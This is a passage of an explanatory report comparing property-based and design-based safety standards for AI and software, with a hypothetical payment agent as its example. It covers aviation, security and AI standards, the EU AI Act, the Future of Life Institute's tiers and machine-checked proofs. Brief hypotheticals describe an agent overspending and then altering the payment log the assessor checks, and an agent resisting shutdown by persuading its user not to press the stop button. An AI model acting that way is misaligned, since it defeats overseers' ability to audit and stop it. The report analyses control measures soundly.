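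The standard specifies kinds of limit and leaves developers to find the values. Certad and colleagues looked for values in almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the lead vehicle never braked harder than about 2.0 m/s². If 2.0 replaces 8 in the example above, the formula gives a required gap of zero, which is wrong because the formula's proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Three hours of ordinary driving probably included few emergency stops, if any. Two developers could therefore consider the same assumption and program their cars to keep very different distances. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, also lists perception errors as outside the standard's scope, so the standard doesn't cover a camera that fails to detect the car in front.

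### Memory safety across languages and hardware

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the memory that belongs to the data it is using, and only while that data exists. The programming languages C and C++ leave much of this to the programmer, and a single mistake can let an attacker take control of a machine. Such mistakes have accounted for about two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in major systems software for over twenty years, according to *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025). Buyers have no widely accepted way to ask for memory safety without naming a technology.

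Watson and colleagues propose a standard that would let buyers require a property, such as "strong memory safety", instead of a particular design. One of their sample policies would require strong memory safety in all networking equipment shipped after 2034. One supplier might offer software in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most unsafe code, and another might offer C++ on CHERI hardware, which detects invalid memory accesses as a program runs. Billions of lines of C and C++ are in use, and Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines would cost about $1 trillion. A rule that required Rust would exclude all that code, while a property requirement could allow some of it to stay in use on different hardware.

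They don't define the property formally and acknowledge that current definitions are inconsistent. They describe strong memory safety as protection that "non-probabilistically" prevents a broad set of vulnerabilities. Placing a program's data at random addresses, a common defence, therefore isn't enough, because an attacker can guess or discover the addresses. Four families of technology qualify: memory-safe languages, formal proofs, hardware protection, and compartments that limit what an attacker can do after breaking into one part of a system.

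However, these technologies don't all enforce the same property. One possible predicate is "no memory access succeeds outside the bounds of its data or after the program has released that data". A Rust program can satisfy it because the compiler rejects faulty code or adds checks, and a C++ program on CHERI can because the hardware blocks the access. A compartment may let the access succeed and only limit the damage. A standard that accepted all four technologies would need a weaker predicate or a separate clause for compartments. The strength of the evidence also varies, since some Rust components contain sections marked "unsafe" that currently depend on human review. Watson and colleagues suggest tiers of assurance, so that a buyer could ask for stronger evidence where failure would be worse.

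### The case for property requirements

The first argument for property requirements is that companies know more about their products than any regulator can, as the law professor Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. If a regulator imposes one solution on every firm, that solution will cost some firms more than necessary and may not work well for others. A firm free to choose can look for the cheapest design that meets the requirement.

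Property requirements should also last longer. The workshop's participants thought that performance standards could accommodate new technology and new hazards, which prescriptive standards generally can't do in the same way. A clause that required a second language model would need rewriting once builders had a better way to check payments, but the clause in the table above would not. That clause could still become outdated if shops start offering payment by instalments, because an agent could then settle 50 euros today and commit the user to paying 500 more.

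The third argument is that people who didn't build a system can check it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion, to prove that cars following RSS in a lane don't collide. The paper also derives monitors from the formal model and uses them to compare the behavior of simulated cars with the model. Statistical evidence about accidents is much harder to collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. They add that testers would have to start again after every change to the planning code.

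All this supports property requirements only if rules achieve outcomes close to those they mandate, which Coglianese calls a crucial assumption. Several performance-based rules have failed to do so.

### Objections and replies

Some goals are hard to measure because the events they concern are rare. An inspector can monitor a factory chimney continuously, but nuclear meltdowns happen too seldom to show whether a plant meets its target. The regulator then has to rely on model predictions, and one workshop participant feared that firms would engage in "legitimate self-delusion" by interpreting their own models too favourably.

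A drafter can sometimes avoid the problem by regulating a quantity that can be measured continuously. Collisions are rare, but the gap to the car in front can be measured at every moment. This works only if the drafter understands how the measured quantity relates to the harm. RSS has a proof that connects the two, subject to its assumptions. Regulators sometimes understand less about how a given level of emissions affects health.

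Firms can also exploit the way regulators measure compliance. Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to pass a laboratory emissions test and then switch to another mode. On the road, the engines emitted more than 40 times the permitted pollution. The deception lasted nearly seven years, and regulators caught Volkswagen only after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of its cars on the road. Manufacturers of heavy truck engines had done something similar in the 1990s.

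Cheating was possible because the regulator measured the engines in one setting and drew conclusions about another. If a monitor checks every real payment, an agent can't gain anything by behaving well only during a test. This argument is weaker for requirements that an assessor can check only by sampling, such as a limit on how often something goes wrong.

Continuous checking doesn't help when the rule leaves out something important. US regulators once required child-resistant packaging for medicines without considering whether adults could open it. According to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), many frustrated adults left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. It took regulators years to require packaging that adults could open but children couldn't. Drafters can add a missing property once they know what it is.

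Small firms may find it expensive to work out their own way to comply, and some would rather be told what to do. Governments and trade associations therefore publish codes of practice, which describe one acceptable method without making it compulsory. Coglianese and Nash warn that such codes can become prescriptive standards in effect. An "equivalency clause" instead prescribes a design but lets a firm use a different one if it can show comparable performance. A small builder of payment agents could then copy the prescribed design, while a larger one could pay for a proof that its own design performs comparably.

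There is little evidence about which approach works better overall. Coglianese and Nash searched for a systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives and found none. In 2017 Coglianese still considered the case for performance standards largely theoretical. Design standards also have a measurement problem, because nobody may know how well the prescribed design performs. Several workshop participants called them a potential "fig leaf" for this reason.

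Coglianese has since questioned whether fixed barriers suit AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based regulation, which requires firms to identify and manage their own risks. They think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for prescriptive rules, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). This objection is stronger against one rule for all AI systems than against a spending limit, which covers a single kind of action and would stay the same if the builder replaced the model.

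Many standards mix the two approaches. US rules for passenger trains require a design in which parts of each carriage absorb the force of a crash, and also set how much force those parts must absorb in tests. US emissions law set a limit and banned "defeat devices", which switch off pollution controls outside the test. The workshop's participants thought a design standard might be preferable where the risk is high and an existing technology is known to work. For the payment agent, the drafters could keep the 100-euro limit as a property and add a design requirement that the agent have no means of altering the payment log. Otherwise, an agent that overspent could also change the log, which the assessor compares with the bank statement.

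## What existing standards and proposals ask for

Standards for aircraft software and for the security of chips and smart cards have long accepted formal proof as evidence, but they contain no requirements like the 100-euro limit. The builder or the customer specifies what a product must do, and the standards govern how the builder shows that it does so. Most of their clauses are therefore design requirements. Some prescribe a process, such as tracing every piece of code to a requirement, and others a technique, such as a formal model. The newer standards for AI mostly follow the same pattern.

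### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards organisation, issued it in December 2011 with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, has equivalent documents. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recognises both as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the rules for airborne software. An applicant who uses this means has to follow it in every applicable respect. The FAA lists the circular as active. EASA, the EU's regulator, recognises the same documents in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

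DO-178C consists of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. One objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements, which the builder writes. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, give the example "the program is never in error state E1", which is a safety property. If the builder includes it, DO-178C requires evidence that the program meets it, as with any other requirement.

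Suppose the payment software had to follow DO-178C. One function takes the total so far, *t*, and a new amount, *x*, both in cents. It must return "settle" if *t* + *x* ≤ 10,000 and "refuse" otherwise. Engineers usually derive tests from this requirement, such as checking that 9,000 and 1,000 give "settle" and that 9,000 and 1,001 give "refuse". They also test abnormal inputs, such as an *x* so large that the sum no longer fits in the memory set aside for it. The sum may then wrap round to a negative number, and the function would wrongly return "settle". The engineers then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, an inadequate requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

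Under DO-333, the engineers can instead write the requirement as a formula and use a tool to prove that the function meets it for all values of *t* and *x*. Structural coverage no longer applies, because a proof doesn't run the code. Moy and Ledinot describe four activities that replace it:

1. Engineers confirm that they have verified every requirement, and they justify every assumption, such as that *t* is never negative.
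2. They check that the requirements specify an output for every input. Here the two cases don't overlap and leave nothing out.
3. They show that each output depends only on the inputs it should. If the decision also depended on the payee's name, a programmer might have left in an exemption for a test account.
4. They look for code that corresponds to no requirement. DO-333 requires a review or a non-formal analysis for this, because any practical formal tool would miss some of that code.

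The supplement counts a method as formal analysis only if it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". *Relation to safety standards*, from the tool vendor AbsInt, quotes this passage. A second language model that reviewed payments would not qualify, however rarely it made a mistake.

Airbus has replaced some testing in this way for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Its engineers write the detailed requirements of each function as formulas and program the function in C. A tool tries to prove that the code matches the formulas. The engineers also examine the compiler's output, because the proof covers the source code but the aircraft runs the compiled version. Airbus found that this took less effort overall than testing each function, partly because the tool can repeat the proofs after a change. The higher-level requirements are still in prose, so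 Airbus continues to test how the functions work together, along with timing and hardware.

Dassault has used proof experimentally on flight control software for its business jets to show that abnormal inputs can't break a few hundred internal conditions. One automatic analysis proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. Engineers had previously justified these conditions by hand, without tests, so Dassault couldn't compare the cost of proof with the cost of testing. The reports of success come from people with a stake in the method. Moy works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools, and Ledinot works for Dassault.

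Moy and Ledinot also report that, since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that implemented its requirements incorrectly. That record doesn't cover accidents in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement.

### Security products

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, separate the property from the evidence more clearly than DO-178C does. A document called the security target states which security functions a product must have, and an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, sets how thoroughly the evaluator must examine them. A higher level means stronger evidence for the product's claims, but those claims may still be modest.

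The Common Criteria (2022) requires formal methods at its two highest assurance levels. EAL6 requires a formal model of the security policy, and EAL7 adds a formal specification of the interface and a formal high-level design. Both levels still require testing. Evaluators repeat a sample of the developer's tests at EAL6 and must confirm all the results at EAL7, and at both levels they check whether the product resists highly capable attackers. According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality".

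For a long time, developers could also choose what to prove. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2022), pointed out that version 3.1 let the developer name the policies to model and gave the evaluator no criterion for criticising the choice. Two products could therefore reach the same level with proofs about very different things. The 2022 version closed this gap by requiring a formal model of all the product's security functions. *Formal methods* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lets developers model only some of these functions during the transition, because a complete model of a complex product can take so much effort.

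The Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), which guides European evaluators, now sets a minimum for what the model must cover in two kinds of product. A security chip's model must cover at least memory management and the loading of new code, if the chip has these functions. For Java Card, a platform that runs several applications on one smart card, the model must cover the firewall that protects each application's data from the others. The developer must then prove the corresponding security objectives. This comes close to a fixed control property because it names the behaviour to prove without dictating how the product achieves it, but it is very narrow. These two kinds of product account for almost all certifications at EAL6 and EAL7 in the past 20 years. The standard itself is still developing, and the part on assurance requirements reached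 its fifth edition in May 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026).

### Controllability and robustness of AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, in 2024. Its subject is close to that of the payment agent's stop clause. It covers whether a controller can observe an AI system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, and how control passes from one person or machine to another.

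ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (late draft, 2023) has vocabulary that would help in writing control properties. It defines a safe state as one "that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". To check this formally, drafters would have to list the unwanted consequences and decide whether "lead to" means "will lead to" or "can lead to". Suppose the payment agent has spent 80 euros, the user pauses it, and no code enforces the spending limit. The user might restart the agent, which might then buy a 40-euro ticket and exceed the limit. If "lead to" means "can lead to", the paused state is unsafe. A model checker could find all such states in a finite model by starting from the states in which the agent has overspent and tracing back every step that could lead to them. The states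 it never reached would be safe, at least with respect to overspending.

The draft describes a transfer of control as one controller releasing a set of control points, such as switches, and another taking them over, ideally "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". An assessor could not test "reasonable", but drafters could express the transfer of control as a safety property, such as "at every moment exactly one controller can approve payments". That would rule out a handover in which both the user and the agent can approve a payment, or neither can.

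The introduction to the draft of TS 8200 describes it as primarily guidance, although one part sets requirements for controllability. The draft relies on functional and non-functional testing for evidence. A builder could use it to decide what to specify, but would still have to supply the deadlines and the list of bad outcomes.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, standardises the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It explains how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove properties such as "no small change to this picture makes the network classify it differently". Such a property can be checked formally, but the builder has to choose which pictures to cover and what counts as a small change.

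### Roads and industrial plants

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends ISO 26262, an older standard that assumes complete safety requirements for each component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 process. The builder constructs an argument that the AI system is safe and derives safety requirements for it from several sources, including the vehicle's own safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and weaknesses found during operation. The builder then moves on to data management and model development.

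The evidence is the safety argument and the material that supports it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the standard to a model that estimates a battery's charge, notes that the builder may have to adjust the requirements if the AI system can't meet them. This is reasonable if another part of the car covers what the AI system can't, for example by cutting the power when the voltage drops too low. But an assessor has to follow the whole chain of requirements to be sure that the builder has not weakened one without making up for it elsewhere.

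A more general specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will cover functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as an emergency shutdown system, responding correctly. It follows a technical report on the same subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The specification's first part sets requirements for "processes, methods, techniques, and architectures", among other things, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. A ballot on the draft of another part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026, and the specification was still under development in October.

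The scheme classifies an AI system by its role in the safety function and by how far existing techniques can deal with it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies this to a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread. The model only informs the operators and is not part of the safety function, so its usage level is one where builders can reduce risk with existing measures. A separate, conventional system shuts the plant down in an emergency, so the shutdown doesn't depend on the model being right. TS 22440 also covers this arrangement, in which ordinary technology keeps an AI-controlled system safe. The payment agent has a similar structure if ordinary code refuses payments over the limit.

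### AI on aircraft

EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE are writing a joint standard for AI on aircraft, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. The draft's title, as given in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), includes the words "Process Standard". *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's W-shaped process, in which the builder designs and validates the model, then implements and verifies it on the aircraft's hardware. The standard draws heavily on DO-178C and also addresses formal methods, according to EUROCAE (2025).

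*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that ED-324 was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December. In June 2027, EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error.

Builders would use ED-324 to comply with rules that EASA is also still preparing. EASA took comments on the third issue of its concept paper on AI until August 2026. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's approach requires builders not only to document their process but also to quantify how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data, verify the model against a formal specification, and show that it behaves stably in all the conditions in which the aircraft may use it. The builder has to write the specification. Schirmer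 (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that EASA aims in its roadmap to first approve machine learning in more than an assisting role by 2035. Schirmer also describes ASTM F3269-21, a drone standard that prescribes an architecture with a safety monitor.

### Government rules in preparation

The EU's AI Act contains a clause much like "The agent always stops when the user tells it to". Article 14, as adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to use a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't set a deadline for the halt or define a safe state, but harmonised standards could specify both. In 2023 the European Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including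 human oversight, record-keeping and robustness. A draft standard on quality management, which is a process requirement, reached public consultation in October 2025. The European standards bodies were still working on the AI standards in November 2026.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to make AI agents secure. In February it announced an initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. Neither step set requirements for builders. Identity matters for a spending limit that covers every copy of an agent, because the bank has to know which copies act for the same user.

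The White House has set a nearer deadline. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines are for implementing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. In auditing, "internal controls" usually means a company's own procedures for preventing errors and fraud. If the new standards use this meaning, an auditor would check how a company manages its work, and could pass a company whose agent overspends.

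### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

A much more demanding proposal comes from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) calls for binding standards that become stricter as systems become more autonomous, general and intelligent. The Future of Life Institute defines strong intelligence as matching human experts on the tasks a model does best. Its five tiers set these conditions for deployment:

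| Tier | Which systems | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks |
| 2 | Strong in two | An assessment, approved by national authorities, that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Formal verification, certified by national authorities, of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use |
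| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | A ban until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The payment agent could easily fall into tier 3. The institute rated OpenAI's o3 as strong in generality and intelligence, and it gives financial trading bots as an example of strong autonomy. An agent that combined a model like o3 with the power to spend money unsupervised would be strong in all three, so its builder would have to prove much more than that it keeps to a spending limit.

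The institute compares the quantitative requirement to the rule for US nuclear plants, whose operators must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. Estimates for AI would be as hard to confirm by observation as those for meltdowns, and would be based on far less engineering experience.

The terms of the formal requirement need definitions before anyone can prove that a system meets it. The institute says the proof must show that the system will never resist being turned off. Part of this can be stated as a safety property, such as "no payments or emails starting two seconds after a stop signal". But an agent could also resist by persuading the user not to press the button, and whether an email does that depends on what it means. "Robustness to malicious use" is even harder to state, since the same request for chemistry advice could come from a student or a poisoner.

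Critics can also object that the requirement would amount to a ban, because nobody can verify a large neural network against specifications this broad. The institute itself calls such networks "unverifiable", but it answers that AI systems may soon write ordinary code that does the same work and comes with a proof. If that happens, the requirement would push builders towards systems made of such code. Until then, it would keep tier 3 systems off the market, which the institute considers acceptable because it expects less general tools to provide almost all the benefits.

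Others fear that a country with strict standards would fall behind its rivals. The institute replies that uncontrollable AI is a greater threat to the country that builds it than any adversary is, and that countries will therefore adopt standards once they recognise the danger. This reply works only if rival governments also recognise the danger in time.

The compute cap avoids most disputes over definitions, since an assessor can count operations. However, it limits the resources that go into a system and sets no requirements for what the system does.

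In nearly every document in the following table, someone else still has to supply the formally checkable property.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Evidence | Formally checkable property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | In use | Process | Tests, reviews and proofs | The builder writes it |
| Common Criteria, EAL6 and EAL7 | In use, with transition rules in the EU | Process and technique | Formal model and proofs, plus testing | The security target supplies it; guidance sets a minimum for chips and Java Card |
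| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published in 2024 | Guidance and requirements on controllability | Mainly tests | The builder must add deadlines and bad outcomes |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | Technique | Formal analysis of a network | Robustness, once the builder chooses the inputs and the size of change |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Process | Safety argument with supporting evidence | The builder derives it |
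| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Process, technique and architecture | Not final | The builder defines the safety function |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft at last report, in October | Process | Not final | The builder writes it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with standards in preparation | A way to stop the system | Depends on the standards | None until someone sets a deadline and defines a safe state |
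| NIST's work on agents | Early stage | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with minimum standards due in January 2027 | Safety teams, auditors and internal controls | Outside audits | None yet |
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Proposal | Properties in tier 3, and a compute cap in tier 4 | Audits, risk estimates or proofs, depending on the tier | Stopping on command, once someone defines resistance |

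## What a formal proof establishes

Under the 100-euro clause drafted earlier, a machine-checked proof about the payment software counts as evidence. The limit is simple enough to prove by hand.

### Proving the 100-euro limit

Let *s* be the amount in euros that the agent has spent, and *p* the amount in euros in accepted requests still pending. Both start at zero. Every payment is a positive amount. The payment software accepts a request for *x* only if *s* + *p* + *x* ≤ 100, and then adds *x* to *p*. Settling moves an amount *y* ≤ *p* from *p* to *s*. Emails and refused requests change neither number.

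The claim to prove is *s* ≤ 100. Unlike with Euclid's method, we can't prove it by showing that no single step can make it false. When *s* = 100 and *p* = 50, the claim is true, but settling the pending 50 euros makes it false.

The agent can never reach that state, because the software would have had to accept requests for 150 euros. So *s* ≤ 100 is an invariant, but it contains too little information to support its own proof. The proof needs an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves from any state in which it is true, whether or not the system can reach that state. The condition "*s* + *p* ≤ 100 and *p* ≥ 0" works:

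| Step | *s* + *p* afterwards | *p* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Accept a request for *x* | *s* + *p* + *x*, which the check keeps at or below 100 | *p* + *x*, which is positive |
| Settle *y* | Unchanged, because *y* only moves from *p* to *s* | *p* − *y*, which is not negative because *y* is at most *p* |
| Send an email or refuse a request | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Since *p* is never negative, *s* is never more than *s* + *p*, and so never more than 100. This limit holds for runs of any length and any sequence of requests.

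The same table can also reveal a faulty design. If a programmer forgets about pending payments, the program might accept a request whenever *s* + *x* ≤ 100. The agent could then request 60 euros twice before any payment settles, and both requests would pass. The reasoning in the row for accepting a request fails because the check no longer ensures that *s* + *p* + *x* stays at or below 100.

### Three ways to check it by machine

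An engineer can use a model checker without supplying an inductive invariant. The checker starts with *s* = *p* = 0, follows every possible step and checks *s* ≤ 100 in each state it reaches. If all amounts are whole euros, there are 5,151 reachable states, and the state *s* = 100, *p* = 50 is not one of them. For the faulty design, the model checker would return a counterexample such as "request 100, request 1, settle 101".

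The number of states grows quickly. Counting in cents gives about 50 million states, and ten independent agents that count in whole euros together have about 10³⁷. Model checkers have ways to handle many states at once, but engineers often have to shrink the model as well. The result also applies only to a limit of 100 euros, whereas the proof in the table holds for any limit.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true together, using built-in rules for arithmetic and common data types. To check the settling step, an engineer asks for values of *s*, *p* and *y* that satisfy the invariant before the step and violate it afterwards. The solver finds that none exist, a result that covers every possible number without trying them one by one. If the engineer uses only *s* ≤ 100 as the invariant, the solver may return *s* = 100, *p* = 50,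 *y* = 50. The engineer must then work out whether the agent can reach that state. If it can, the program has a bug. If it can't, the invariant is too weak.

Deductive verification works on the text of a program. The programmer writes what must be true before a function runs and what will be true afterwards. For the settling function, the invariant and 0 < *y* ≤ *p* must hold beforehand, and the invariant must hold again at the end. A tool turns the code and these conditions into formulas. The tool may send the formulas to an SMT solver, or a person or AI system may prove them in a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, where a small core program called the kernel checks every step.

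Automation still leaves work for the programmer. If the code settles several payments in a loop, the tool usually needs a condition that stays true on every pass, which here is the same invariant. Dafny is a programming language that relies on SMT solvers. According to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), its users often have to write such conditions themselves, and most developers have never learned the logic involved. The paper proposes a tool that uses language models to add the conditions.

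### From a model to running code

The model above has two numbers, but real payment software might have a database of payments, a log and several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). Refinement is a way to carry a proof from a simple model to a more detailed program.

The engineer first maps each state of the program to a state of the model. Here *s* could be the sum of the payments that the database marks as settled, and *p* the sum of those it marks as pending. The engineer then shows that the program starts in a state where both sums are zero, and that each of its steps either matches a step of the model or leaves *s* and *p* unchanged, as writing to the log does. Every trace of the program then corresponds to a trace of the model, so the program also stays within the limit.

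Suppose two threads each handle a request for 60 euros. Both run the check while *s* and *p* are zero, so both requests pass and each thread then adds 60 to the pending total. The second addition matches no step of the model, in which the second request would not pass the check, so the refinement proof fails. The programmer could fix this with a lock that makes the check and the addition a single step.

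Refinement preserves trace properties like the spending limit, but not necessarily secrecy, as Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit showed.

A proof about a model covers only the design unless the link between the model and the code is also proved. Category Labs, which has verified parts of the Monad blockchain, reports that verifying one of its features found design problems but could miss errors where the code had diverged from the model. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) test this link rather than prove it. They had AI agents copy functions line by line into Lean from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. The project has produced 18,898 theorems and lemmas and 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the interpreter or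 corrupt memory. The theorems are about the copies, however, and a copy could still differ from the original on an untested input.

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which is why Airbus examines the binary, the machine code that its compiler produces. One alternative is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq in 2005, showed that this was possible for a realistic compiler, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Another alternative is to prove the property directly about the binary. The proofs are longer, but they don't depend on the compiler, and the method works for programs in any language.

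### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that a proof doesn't check but that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system. For the payment agent, it includes the formal statement of the limit, the assumption that the bank takes each amount once, the model of the processor, the proof checker and the physical machine. An error in any of them could let the agent overspend even though the proof is valid.

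The Ethereum Foundation listed the trusted base for a Lean verification of parts of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes the official model of RISC-V, a family of processors; the software that translates this model and SP1's own rules into Lean; and the theorem statements and any axioms or hypotheses they rely on. If the verified program itself runs in Lean, the list also includes Lean's runtime, the supporting code such programs need.

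*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which means running it on random inputs. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof about zlib didn't cover. A buffer overflow is an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

### From seL4 to 180 million lines

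For a long time, formal proofs were too expensive for any real software except small, critical programs. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) whose developers proved in 2009 that its C code matched its specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof was 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, one expert verifies fewer than 450 lines of code a year.

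In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported using Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs come to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

The project started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library has one or more entry points, small programs that pass whatever bytes they receive to the library. For instance, an entry point for a library that reads XML files would pass the bytes on as if they were a file.

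Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into the property that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). Claude proved it for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

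The attempt to prove that the libraries never crash also revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML (CVE-2026-56132), and others were logic errors. Where Claude had to change the code to finish a proof, the theorem applies only to the repaired version.

The proofs assume that each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor that works correctly, with a fixed amount of memory and a version of Linux that behaves as the model describes. They also assume static linking, which means that the binary contains all the library code it needs instead of loading it at startup. The proofs don't cover functions that no entry point reaches, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Claude couldn't complete a proof for some entry points, and Anthropic is publishing the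 specifications for those along with many of the finished proofs.

The choice of processor matters most in practice. Anthropic used RISC-V and a version of the standard C library called musl, but it acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" processors and with a different version of the C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains how much harder this setting is. musl uses 14 RISC-V instructions to compare two pieces of text, while the more common glibc uses 316 on the x86 processor that Leip's team chose. The team has nevertheless proved a security property of a complete run of one x86 program with glibc. The proof assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and it allows the program to crash during start-up.

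The seL4 proof showed that the code does what its specification describes, while most of the Anthropic project's proofs show only that the code doesn't crash. The two projects are therefore less alike than their line counts and timescales suggest, and some of the Anthropic project's speed comes from proving less. But the project also produced two stronger results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. The researchers then compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. OpenNET describes the remaining differences as known edge cases.

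Google DeepMind has since used AI to prove a richer set of properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified ARM machine code from the library behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, and a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The result covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

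### Who checks the proofs?

A proof of 180 million lines is too long for anyone to read. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that a problem of this kind undermined the idea of proving programs correct. They said mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors, and not merely because a proof has been written down. In their view, proofs about programs don't get this attention because they are long and dull and each concerns a single program, and a computer's announcement that a program is "verified" can't replace it. They also pointed out that specifications of real programs are themselves long and complicated, and that programs change so often that an existing proof may not apply to the current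 version.

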